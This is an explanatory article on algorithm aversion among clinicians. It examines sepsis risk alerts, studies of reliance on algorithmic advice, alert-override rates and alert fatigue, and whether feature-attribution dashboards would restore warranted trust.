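# Algorithm aversion among clinicians and whether feature-attribution explanations restore trust

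## The problem and the argument for explanations

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same advice would get from a person. In hospitals, the term usually comes up in discussions of clinical decision support, which is software that gives doctors and nurses alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient. Clinicians often dismiss its output. A common remedy is to show, next to the score, which of the patient's data raised or lowered it. Developers call this display an explanation and expect it to restore trust. It is easy to confuse whether it does so with whether the algorithm deserves that trust.

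In a typical case, a nurse on a general ward opens a patient's chart to enter observations, and an alert covers part of the screen because the patient's sepsis score has crossed the hospital's threshold. The patient looks much the same as an hour ago, and other patients are waiting. The nurse can call a doctor, who may order blood cultures and start antibiotics, or close the alert and carry on, which counts as an override.

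### Sepsis and the risk score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Common signs include fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing and confusion (World Health Organization, *Sepsis*, 2024), all of which have other causes. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) gives the newest estimate of 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, using a more inclusive definition than the group's earlier count.

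No single test settles a diagnosis of sepsis, so the current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), has clinicians grade their suspicion. Sepsis is "probable" when it is the most likely diagnosis and "possible" when another diagnosis is also likely. The timing of treatment depends on that grade. According to the Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), a patient with probable sepsis should get antimicrobial drugs at once, ideally within an hour. A patient with possible sepsis who is not in shock should have a rapid investigation first, and the drugs within three hours if the concern persists. If infection looks unlikely and there is no shock, the panel suggests withholding the drugs and watching closely. The panel rates the evidence for all of these timings as very low in certainty,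 so a doctor who hesitates over an alert is not going against settled evidence.

Delays in treating sepsis can still be fatal, which is the reason for wanting software to monitor patients' charts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites earlier research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

A sepsis risk model calculates a score from data the hospital already records. The usual inputs, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Predictive Modeling for Early Detection of Sepsis in Hospitalized Patients*, are vital signs, laboratory values, and patient details such as age and chronic illness. One of the most widely deployed models belongs to Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records. By the company's count, 731 hospitals were using its second version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter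 Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version uses 66 input features and produces a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 30 does not mean a 30% probability of sepsis. Each health system picks the threshold above which an alert appears. With the first version, the alert was a pop-up that interrupted the doctor or nurse who opened the chart, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

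Older bedside scores are simple enough to check by hand. SIRS, for example, counts how many of four measurements (temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count) fall outside set limits. Epic's second version is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which is too complex to follow at the bedside because it adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the ones before it.

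An explainable dashboard shows the risk score with a breakdown of what contributed to it. The usual method is feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to that particular prediction. The screen typically shows these estimates as bars, indicating whether each input raised or lowered the predicted risk. A related display is already on the market. Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the maker, describe it in *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*. The display is part of a test that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2024, which clinicians order for patients with a suspected infection. The model uses up to 22 measurements to calculate a probability of sepsis and assign the patient to one of four risk categories. The results screen also shows which data most influenced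 the score.

An invented patient is on a ward where the average risk of sepsis is 2%. That is realistic but slightly low, since Wong and colleagues report rates between 2.2% and 7.1% of hospital encounters at four US health systems. A model that uses only her blood lactate, heart rate and age puts her risk at 26%. (Lactate tends to build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, and doctors treat a high level as a warning.) Unlike Epic's score, this 26% is a probability. A plain display shows only that figure, while an explainable one divides the 24-percentage-point difference between her risk and the ward average among the three inputs. With either display, if the model's probabilities are accurate, 26 of every 100 patients like her have sepsis or will soon develop it.

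### Trust and reliance

Researchers in this field use "trust" to mean several things. The definition that best suits the ward comes from *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people work with systems such as autopilots and factory controllers. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The nurse with the pop-up is in such a situation, because she does not know whether the patient has sepsis and will have to answer for the decision. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, an article on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by proposing that people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive before they form the intention.

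Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how far the system's output changes what the clinician decides. Lee and See distinguish it from trust, which guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it, because time is short or using it takes more effort than the benefit justifies. Conversely, a doctor on a ward who does not trust a score may still order the cultures because hospital policy requires it. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of decisions.

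The standard measure of reliance on numerical advice is the weight of advice. It needs two estimates from the same person, one before the advice and one after:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor examines the invented patient and puts her risk of sepsis at 10%, then sees the model's estimate of 26% and settles on 14%. The weight of advice is (14 − 10) ÷ (26 − 10) = 0.25, which means the doctor moved a quarter of the way toward the model's estimate. Ignoring the model would give 0 and adopting its figure would give 1. A negative value means the doctor moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means the doctor overshot it. The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and unstable when the two are close, so researchers tend to leave such cases out. Many of them call the result a measure of trust. Nicolson,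 Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, classify it as reliance, which is more accurate because it records what the doctor did with the model's estimate.

A weight of 0.25 may be too low or far too high, depending on how good the advice was. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is better than one's own judgement and not following it when it is worse. Failing to follow better output is under-reliance, and following worse output is over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues turn these definitions into a rule that a computer can apply to estimates of fetal age from ultrasound images. Suppose the true age is 30 weeks, the sonographer first estimates 26 and the model estimates 29. The model is closer, so a sonographer who moves towards its estimate relies appropriately and one who stays at 26 under-relies. If the model had estimated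 20 weeks, any move towards it would have been over-reliance. The rule does not take into account how accurate the final estimate is. If the model had estimated 33 weeks, it would have been three weeks out and the sonographer four. A sonographer who then changed the estimate from 26 to 39 would still count as relying appropriately, because 39 is nearer to 33 than 26 is, even though the final estimate would be nine weeks out.

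Reliance is harder to judge with risk scores, because a fetus has a true age but a single patient's true risk cannot be observed. If the hypothetical patient turns out not to have sepsis, the model's 26% could still be right, because it implies that 74 of every 100 such patients do not have it. It takes many patients to tell whether the doctor's estimates or the model's are more accurate. Alerts are easier to judge because later events show whether each one was correct. Acting on a false alert is over-reliance, and dismissing a true one is under-reliance if the clinician would have missed the sepsis without it.

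### The argument

The case for explanations draws on work about trust in automation that predates the current software. Lee and See write that trust in a machine can rest on its performance so far, the purpose its designers had for it, and its process, meaning how it works. They say operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and those algorithms seem capable of doing the job in the present situation. In the medical version of this argument, Nicolson and colleagues hypothesize that explanations raise trust, trust raises reliance, and decisions improve. They also note that the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers of high-risk systems to be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. They read this as an assumption that explanations improve oversight.

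Applied to the ward, and with the premises that usually go unstated written in, the argument is this:

1. Clinicians under-rely on algorithms that would improve their decisions.
2. They do so because they cannot see the grounds of the output.
3. Feature attributions show those grounds.
4. Clinicians who see the grounds rely more on the output.
5. They rely more when the output is right, and less when it is wrong.

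If all five hold, dashboards with feature attributions restore warranted trust.

Step 1 claims that clinicians dismiss many alerts and assumes that following those alerts would have led to better care. A high dismissal rate proves under-reliance only if that assumption is true. If most of the alerts are false, or reach doctors who have already started treatment, clinicians may be right to dismiss them, and there is no lost trust to restore.

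Step 2 assumes that clinicians ignore the model because they cannot see how it uses its 66 features, a problem usually called opacity. Nobody disputes that the model is opaque, but clinicians may have other reasons for ignoring it, such as lack of time or a recent run of false alarms. A bar chart of feature attributions would not remove those reasons.

Step 3 depends heavily on what "grounds" means. An attribution explains why the model produced its risk score. A doctor who asks why the risk is so high may want to know what is wrong with the patient, which is a different question even when both answers mention the same lactate result.

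Step 4 is about what clinicians do, so establishing it takes evidence that explanations change their decisions. Evidence that clinicians prefer dashboards with attributions is not enough, because they may like an explanation, call it useful and ask to keep it, and still make the decisions they would have made without it. Evidence of changed decisions does not, however, establish step 5.

The conclusion in step 5 includes the word "warranted", and without it the argument could lead to harm. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis alerts are true, and clinicians act on half of the alerts but can't tell which are true. They act on 10 true alerts and 40 false ones. If an explanation makes every alert more persuasive, so that they act on 80%, they treat 16 true cases and 64 false ones. Six more patients get early treatment, but 24 more get a work-up and perhaps drugs for an illness they do not have. Unneeded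 antibiotics contribute to resistance, to which WHO directly attributes 1.27 million deaths in 2019, and intravenous fluids can overload a patient who did not need them. Now suppose the explanation instead helps clinicians tell true alerts from false ones, so that they act on the same 16 true alerts but only 24 false ones. The same six patients benefit, and 16 others avoid needless treatment. Clinicians now act on 40 alerts instead of the original 50, so a study that measured only how often they followed the algorithm would record this better result as a failure.

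Low scores can also be dangerous. A doctor who is uneasy about a patient may see a risk of 1%, with a bar chart explaining it, and decide to wait until morning. If the model has missed something that the doctor had half noticed, the explanation has helped to override the doctor's unease, which was the only check that was working.

Blanket reliance may be acceptable for some models that beat clinicians on average. But an instruction to follow the score would then work as well as an explanation, and clinicians would no longer catch the cases the model gets wrong, which is why the hospital keeps them in the loop. The invented patient could be one of those cases. Bleeding inside the abdomen can also raise the lactate and the heart rate. If those two values and her age were unchanged, the model would return the same 26% and the dashboard would show the same three bars, whether she had sepsis or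 was losing blood.

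## What algorithm aversion is, and whether clinicians show it

Step 1 of the argument is that clinicians under-rely on algorithms that would improve their decisions. Psychologists have studied reluctance to use algorithms for decades, mostly with students and online volunteers, and "algorithm aversion" now refers to at least three claims. Some writers mean that people give advice less weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Others mean that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Still others mean under-reliance, which is using an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants.

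Only under-reliance is a mistake by definition. A doctor who gives a colleague's opinion more weight than the same opinion from a computer may be overrating the colleague rather than underrating the computer, and one who abandons a model after a run of bad errors may have learned something true about it. Evidence that doctors do either supports step 1 only if the algorithm was also more accurate.

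### Formulas against experts

The belief that algorithms usually predict better than experts goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. His *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared two ways of making predictions about a person. In the clinical method an expert weighs the information, while in the statistical method a fixed formula combines it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. They also cite a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies of human health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed people by 10% on average.

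Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result applies only when there are few possible outcomes, a computer can read the data, and performance is judged only on average. Sepsis alerts fit these conditions fairly well. The patient either develops sepsis or does not, the chart is already electronic, and a hospital can judge the alerts over thousands of patients. But a doctor at the bedside can also see signs that nobody has charted, such as grey skin or a new vagueness in conversation. A formula that does better than doctors on average can still do worse for patients whose most telling signs are not in the chart.

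According to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), the first scholarly mention of distrust of algorithms may be a passage in Meehl's book about experts' sceptical reaction to his findings. Similar anecdotes circulated for decades before anyone tested whether people distrust algorithms, and by then many researchers assumed that they did.

### Losing confidence after an error

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst and colleagues, who ran five experiments on what happens when people see an algorithm perform. In one, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They used application data, such as test scores and interview ratings, to predict how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

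The researchers split the participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, and another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten new students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

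On those ten students, the model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by nearly 27, so the model was the better choice. Yet people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's confidence in themselves differed much less, averaging 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen their own mistakes, and this difference could be due to chance.

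The pattern held when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, and in two online experiments on a different task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice the size of the model's. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform. Although 83% of them saw the model do better, they were still among the least likely to choose it.

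The effect is real but not enormous. In the largest experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues looked separately at people who thought the model likelier than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Of those who had not seen it perform, 63% chose it, and of those who had, 55% did. Part of the trouble seems to be inflated expectations. The control group in that experiment expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states at exactly the right rank, and it managed 6. (The participants themselves managed about 2.)

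This is under-reliance as well as abandonment, because the model was better in every experiment and people lost money by rejecting it. The finding is hard to apply to a ward for two reasons. Participants had no information that the model lacked, whereas nurses often have some. Participants also had to either accept the model's forecasts unchanged or reject them, though later experiments let people adjust them. However, staff on a ward may judge an algorithm more harshly than participants did in the laboratory. Staff soon notice a false alert on a patient who is plainly well, but a patient who gets antibiotics early and never deteriorates can look much like one who never had sepsis.

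### When people prefer the algorithm

People who have not yet seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to a person's. Logg and colleagues asked 202 volunteers to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them revise their guesses. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so it could truthfully be attributed to an algorithm for some volunteers and to other people for the rest. The weight of advice, meaning how far volunteers moved from their first guess toward the advice as a fraction of the distance between them, averaged 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Volunteers also gave more weight to advice labeled as an algorithm's when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues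 call this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected volunteers to give more weight to the advice labeled as coming from people.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, too, people who had not seen the model perform favoured it or were indifferent. Many later writers still cite Dietvorst and colleagues as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

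People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked people, before they had seen any forecasts, whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore confidence in oneself, and clinicians reading a risk score are nearly always comparing it with their own judgement.

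People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still give it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some of 671 participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and told the others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the one person's estimate a weight of 0.5 and the pooled estimate a weight close to 1. They actually gave the person 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, so the shortfall was larger for the algorithm.

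The result most relevant to hospitals comes from an experiment in which Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 online volunteers and 70 professionals who worked in US national security. One question was whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, so their resistance was broader than algorithm aversion. When the advice came from an algorithm, they ended up less accurate than the volunteers, who had listened to it. Logg and colleagues suggest that the same habit could explain why doctors resist algorithms, but the experiment included no doctors, and the two groups differed in more than expertise.

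Reluctance varies with the task. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. One experiment advertised advice from either an algorithm or a human. For financial advice, 1.6% of people clicked on the algorithm's advertisement and 1.8% on the human's; for dating advice, 0.5% and 2.1% did. More people clicked on the algorithm's dating advertisement when it presented data as the best way to choose a partner, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, a summary of the same research. How people see a task seems to matter more than the task itself. Participants who read that numerical indicators drive share prices relied on an algorithm's stock forecast nearly twice as much as those who read that feelings do.

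Castelo and colleagues add that people are less willing to use algorithms when the stakes are high, such as in diagnosis. By their account, people might either accept or resist a sepsis score. They tend to leave calculations from measurements to machines, but a patient may die if the score is wrong. The participants were consumers, so settling the question requires experiments on clinicians.

### What clinicians do with the advice

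Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether physicians treat the same advice differently when they think a machine produced it. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The internists and emergency physicians often read chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that they came from CHEST-AI, a deep-learning model, and the others that they came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on a par with experts. Each participant received six accurate suggestions and two wrong ones.

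Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The other physicians showed no reliable difference. The label had no detectable effect on the accuracy of either group's final diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues scored each diagnosis only by whether the physician agreed with the suggestion, so the accuracy result also reflects how much physicians relied on the advice. The radiologists followed the AI's advice about as often as Dr Johnson's, although they rated it lower.

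They often accepted wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted the wrong diagnosis both times they received one, as did 42% of the other physicians. Only 28% and 17%, respectively, rejected it both times. Following a machine's wrong output is the opposite of algorithm aversion. Researchers call it automation bias when clinicians rely too heavily on a system and check less themselves, but the term doesn't quite fit here because Dr Johnson misled the physicians about as easily. Gaube and colleagues think the suggested diagnosis may have acted as an anchor, leading physicians to look for signs that agreed with it.

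The timing of the advice may partly explain why these physicians followed it too readily while the national security professionals ignored it. The professionals had committed to an estimate before seeing any advice, whereas the physicians saw the case and the advice together. This is a guess, because neither research team varied the order. The physicians were also doing a short online exercise with no patient at risk, and many were early in their careers.

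Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) measured both errors directly in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 fictional cases, accepting or rejecting a diagnosis and recommendation that a language model had written. Ten recommendations were correct and eleven were deliberately wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly.

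Participants accepted correct recommendations more often than wrong ones (84% against 50%). These figures treat 50 unrecorded decisions, from a group with a 45-second limit, as rejections. Excluding those decisions, the figures are 87% and 52%. Overall, participants made the right decision 66% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 48% of the time, and rejecting every one 52%. Over-reliance was more common than under-reliance, with 374 cases against 112.

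Participants also trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, before they knew which ones were wrong. Choudhury and colleagues note that this is a difference between averages, so it does not prove that the people who accepted a bad recommendation doubted it at the time.

Participants also did not give up on the system after seeing it fail. By the seventeenth case they had received at least seven wrong recommendations, with feedback on each, and 53 of the 68 still accepted the correct one that came next. That is higher acceptance than Dietvorst and colleagues' results might suggest, but the tasks differed. Their participants had to accept or reject a model in advance for a whole series of forecasts, while these clinicians could judge each recommendation individually, as they would an alert.

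The study is a pilot with several limitations. The system it tested was wrong more than half the time. No hospital would knowingly install such a system, and under-reliance might have been higher or lower with a more accurate one. Nurses do not usually make primary care diagnoses. The researchers drafted the cases with ChatGPT and a 2010 textbook, and only one physician reviewed them.

Other clinicians have relied too little on AI advice. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 experiment in which Küper, Lodde and colleagues had 223 dermatologists classify images with AI advice. The dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but mostly kept to their own judgement in both cases. They were specialists working in their own field, as were the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment, who more often rejected the wrong advice. Expertise seems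 to protect clinicians against bad advice, but it may also lead them to ignore some good advice.

### The opinion of colleagues

Clinicians may have a reason to avoid even an accurate algorithm, because their peers may consider them less skilled for using it. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 276 practising clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a physician and rated that physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for a physician who used no AI, 4.99 for one who used generative AI to verify decisions, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for making them. The same clinicians acknowledged that such tools can improve accuracy.

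Patients may have similar views. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated physicians as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned AI. Ratings were lower even when the physician was described as using AI only for administration. The differences were smaller than among clinicians, but participants were also less willing to book an appointment.

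If doctors sense this disapproval, they could avoid a tool they believe to be accurate, and feature attributions would not change that. Neither experiment measured whether doctors do this. The motive is probably weaker for sepsis alerts than for chatbots, because the hospital installs the alerts and they appear without the doctor asking for help.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis model that did well in published tests elsewhere. Nobody has checked it on the hospital's own patients, and a doctor there ignores it, but the model would have worked well there. By the accuracy-based definition, the doctor under-relies on it, and some patients are worse off as a result.

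It is harder to say that the doctor reasoned badly, because a model's accuracy can change from one hospital to another. If a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, 38% of its alerts would be correct at the highest sepsis rate that Wong and colleagues report (7.1%), but only 15% at the lowest (2.2%). These figures hold only if the model performs equally well in both places, which would need to be checked.

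"Under-reliance" is therefore a fair description of the outcome, but it doesn't explain the doctor's behavior. One way to test for bias against algorithms would be to ask how much weight the doctor would give a new consultant whose record was equally unknown. If the doctor would give the consultant just as little, they are cautious about untested advice of any kind, and the sensible remedy is to test the model locally and show them the results.

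A doctor might say the model is useless but order blood cultures every time it alerts. A researcher who relied on the doctor's stated opinion might report algorithm aversion, even though the doctor follows every alert. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment showed a milder form of this mismatch, since their ratings were lower but their diagnoses were unchanged. If most of the alerts are false, this doctor's problem is over-reliance, and a dashboard that raised trust would do nothing to correct it.

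The experiments support step 1 for some clinicians and some tasks, but not as a general rule. The best demonstrations of under-reliance come from students, online volunteers and a small group of national security staff. Among clinicians, the dermatologists' low reliance comes closest to what step 1 describes. Gaube and colleagues, however, found that many physicians accepted wrong advice, and over-reliance was the more common error in Choudhury and colleagues' study. None of these experiments tested how busy nurses respond to repeated alerts during a shift. They gave people one case at a time and asked them to consider the advice, which makes people more likely to take it seriously and may well hide the kind of dismissal that worries hospitals.

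## What clinicians do with alerts in hospitals

Hospital software logs each alert and the button the clinician pressed, so researchers can study when clinicians dismiss alerts during ordinary shifts. Much of this research concerns rule-based alerts, which appear whenever a patient's data meet a fixed condition. For example, a drug-interaction alert appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that a database lists as risky together.

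Doctors override most of these alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. These figures support step 1 of the argument, that clinicians under-rely on useful algorithms, less strongly than they appear to, because many of the overrides were sound decisions and some barely counted as overrides.

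### What an override means

Judging whether a clinician was right to override an alert requires reviewing the patient's record. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports such a review for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, using alerts from 2009 to 2011. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the 24,849 that remained. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, drew eight overrides at random from each, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Because the sample came only from these clinicians, the share of appropriate overrides among typical clinicians could well differ.

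Doctors who are right to dismiss most alerts can still dismiss important ones. The other 158 overrides involved drug combinations that put 45 patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin activity.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found studies in which reviewers judged 3.2% of alert overrides inappropriate and others in which the figure was more than 90%. Differences between doctors are unlikely to explain the whole range, because the alerts covered different drugs and reviewers had no common standard for what counts as appropriate.

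The log can also be a misleading record of what the doctor did. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reasons were "will monitor as recommended" (33%) and "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). In about 60% of overrides, then, the physician prescribed both drugs but reported following the alert's advice on monitoring or dose. Some may have picked a reason only to close the alert quickly.

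*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a physician may override a warning while prescribing, then later stop one of the drugs or order an ECG. The software still records this as an override. In the same study, 88.4% of the prescribers who answered a survey rated the system moderately to very useful, despite a high override rate.

### Alert fatigue

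The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, say it occurs when excessive or irrelevant alerts lead people to engage too little with alerts in general, including important ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* compares the result to automatism, since clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss true ones.

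Closing an alert without reading it differs from reading it and rejecting it, but both are logged as overrides. One doctor may override a drug interaction alert knowing that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, while another closes the window without noticing which drugs it names.

Researchers rarely measure fatigue separately. Of the 22 systematic reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one defined it measurably, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If clinicians override every type at about the same high rate, fatigue is a likely cause. If they override one type much more often than its relevance warrants, they may be misjudging it, or its design may hide how serious the warning is. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring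 fatigue as a large and lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline.

Alert fatigue can cause under-reliance, because clinicians who have stopped reading alerts will miss the true ones. This can happen even without any prejudice against algorithms. Clinicians would probably also start to ignore a laboratory technician who telephoned the ward 20 times a day, usually with a false alarm.

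### When most sepsis alerts are false

Another difficulty with sepsis alerts is that sepsis is uncommon even among hospital patients. The hypothetical model from the previous section detects 80% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of patients without sepsis (its specificity). Suppose it monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 2% have sepsis.

Of the 20 patients with sepsis, the model flags 16 and misses 4. Of the 980 without it, the model wrongly flags 98. The ward gets 114 alerts:

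positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 16 ÷ (16 + 98) = 14%

A nurse who dismissed all 114 alerts would be right about 98 of them, or 86%. The model isn't bad by ordinary standards. False alerts outnumber true ones because there are 49 times as many patients without sepsis as with it, and even a small error rate among them produces many alerts.

Whether it is reasonable to dismiss an alert depends on what responding would involve. With 98 false alerts for 16 true ones, a response is worthwhile on average only if its benefit when an alert is true is more than about six times its burden when an alert is false. A quick look at the patient easily meets that condition. If each check takes five minutes, staff spend nine and a half hours checking all 114 patients, or about 36 minutes for each case of sepsis. Starting antibiotics for all 114 is much harder to justify. A nurse who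 checks the patient, finds nothing worrying and closes the alert may be using it as intended, even though this is logged as an override.

The override rate also doesn't show which alerts the staff dismissed. Two wards could each override 98 of these 114 alerts but dismiss different ones.

| | True alerts acted on | True alerts dismissed | False alerts acted on | False alerts dismissed | Override rate |
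|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 16 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 86% |
| Ward B | 2 | 14 | 14 | 84 | 86% |

Staff on ward A rely on the model perfectly, while staff on ward B dismiss alerts more or less at random and miss 14 patients. Studies of under-reliance therefore have to separate overrides of true alerts from overrides of false ones. Ideally, they would also record whether the team had already started treatment.

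### Alerts that told clinicians little

The most widely criticised sepsis model is the first version of Epic's. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, which means it had a 63% chance of scoring a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would have a 50% chance.

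At the alert threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Of the flagged hospitalisations, 843 involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. All but 183 of those 843 patients had received timely antibiotics, so about one flagged hospitalisation in 38 involved a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

These figures measure the model's accuracy, not how often doctors dismissed it. But a doctor would have had good reason to pay it little attention, even with a better display. Tuttle and colleagues cite external validations of the same version elsewhere, with areas under the curve ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

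Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which is questionable because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The second version is a tree ensemble that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. When Wong and colleagues compared the two versions at four health systems in 2026, the newer one did better at every site. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. Epic counted more than 100 healthcare organisations still using the original in August 2025.

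The newer version still produces mostly false alerts. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, researchers ran it for months without showing clinicians the scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that, at a threshold chosen to balance missed cases and false alerts, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the encounters it flagged involved sepsis. Although sepsis was more common (2.9%) than in the example of 1,000 patients, these results are a little worse because the model flagged 19.3% of patients without sepsis.

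Staff may also suspect sepsis before the model flags it. At Mass General Brigham, the model's area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which suggests that the model did better once a clinician was already investigating. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop in a similar test at their four health systems. In the cases the model caught there, its score typically crossed the threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order that showed clinicians suspected sepsis. The new version therefore seems to add more to clinicians' own judgement at some hospitals than at others.

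An alert can achieve little even when it is right more often, as a system at the University of Pennsylvania shows. Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues (2019) built Early Warning System 2.0, a model with 587 input features, for patients outside intensive care who had been in hospital for more than a day. They set a high threshold to limit alert fatigue, aiming for about ten alerts a day across three hospitals. The model caught only 26% of cases of severe sepsis or septic shock, but 29% of its alerts were true, about twice the share in the example.

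The system ran silently for about six months. Then, for eight months, it alerted nurses through the electronic record and sent text messages to doctors and other prescribers. The team compared the patients it flagged in each period. During the alert period, more patients had lactate tests (11.7%, up from 8.0%) and intravenous fluid boluses (25.5%, up from 21.7%) within three hours of the flag. Antibiotic use and deaths hardly changed. Patients who went to intensive care got there sooner, after a median of 8 hours rather than 16.

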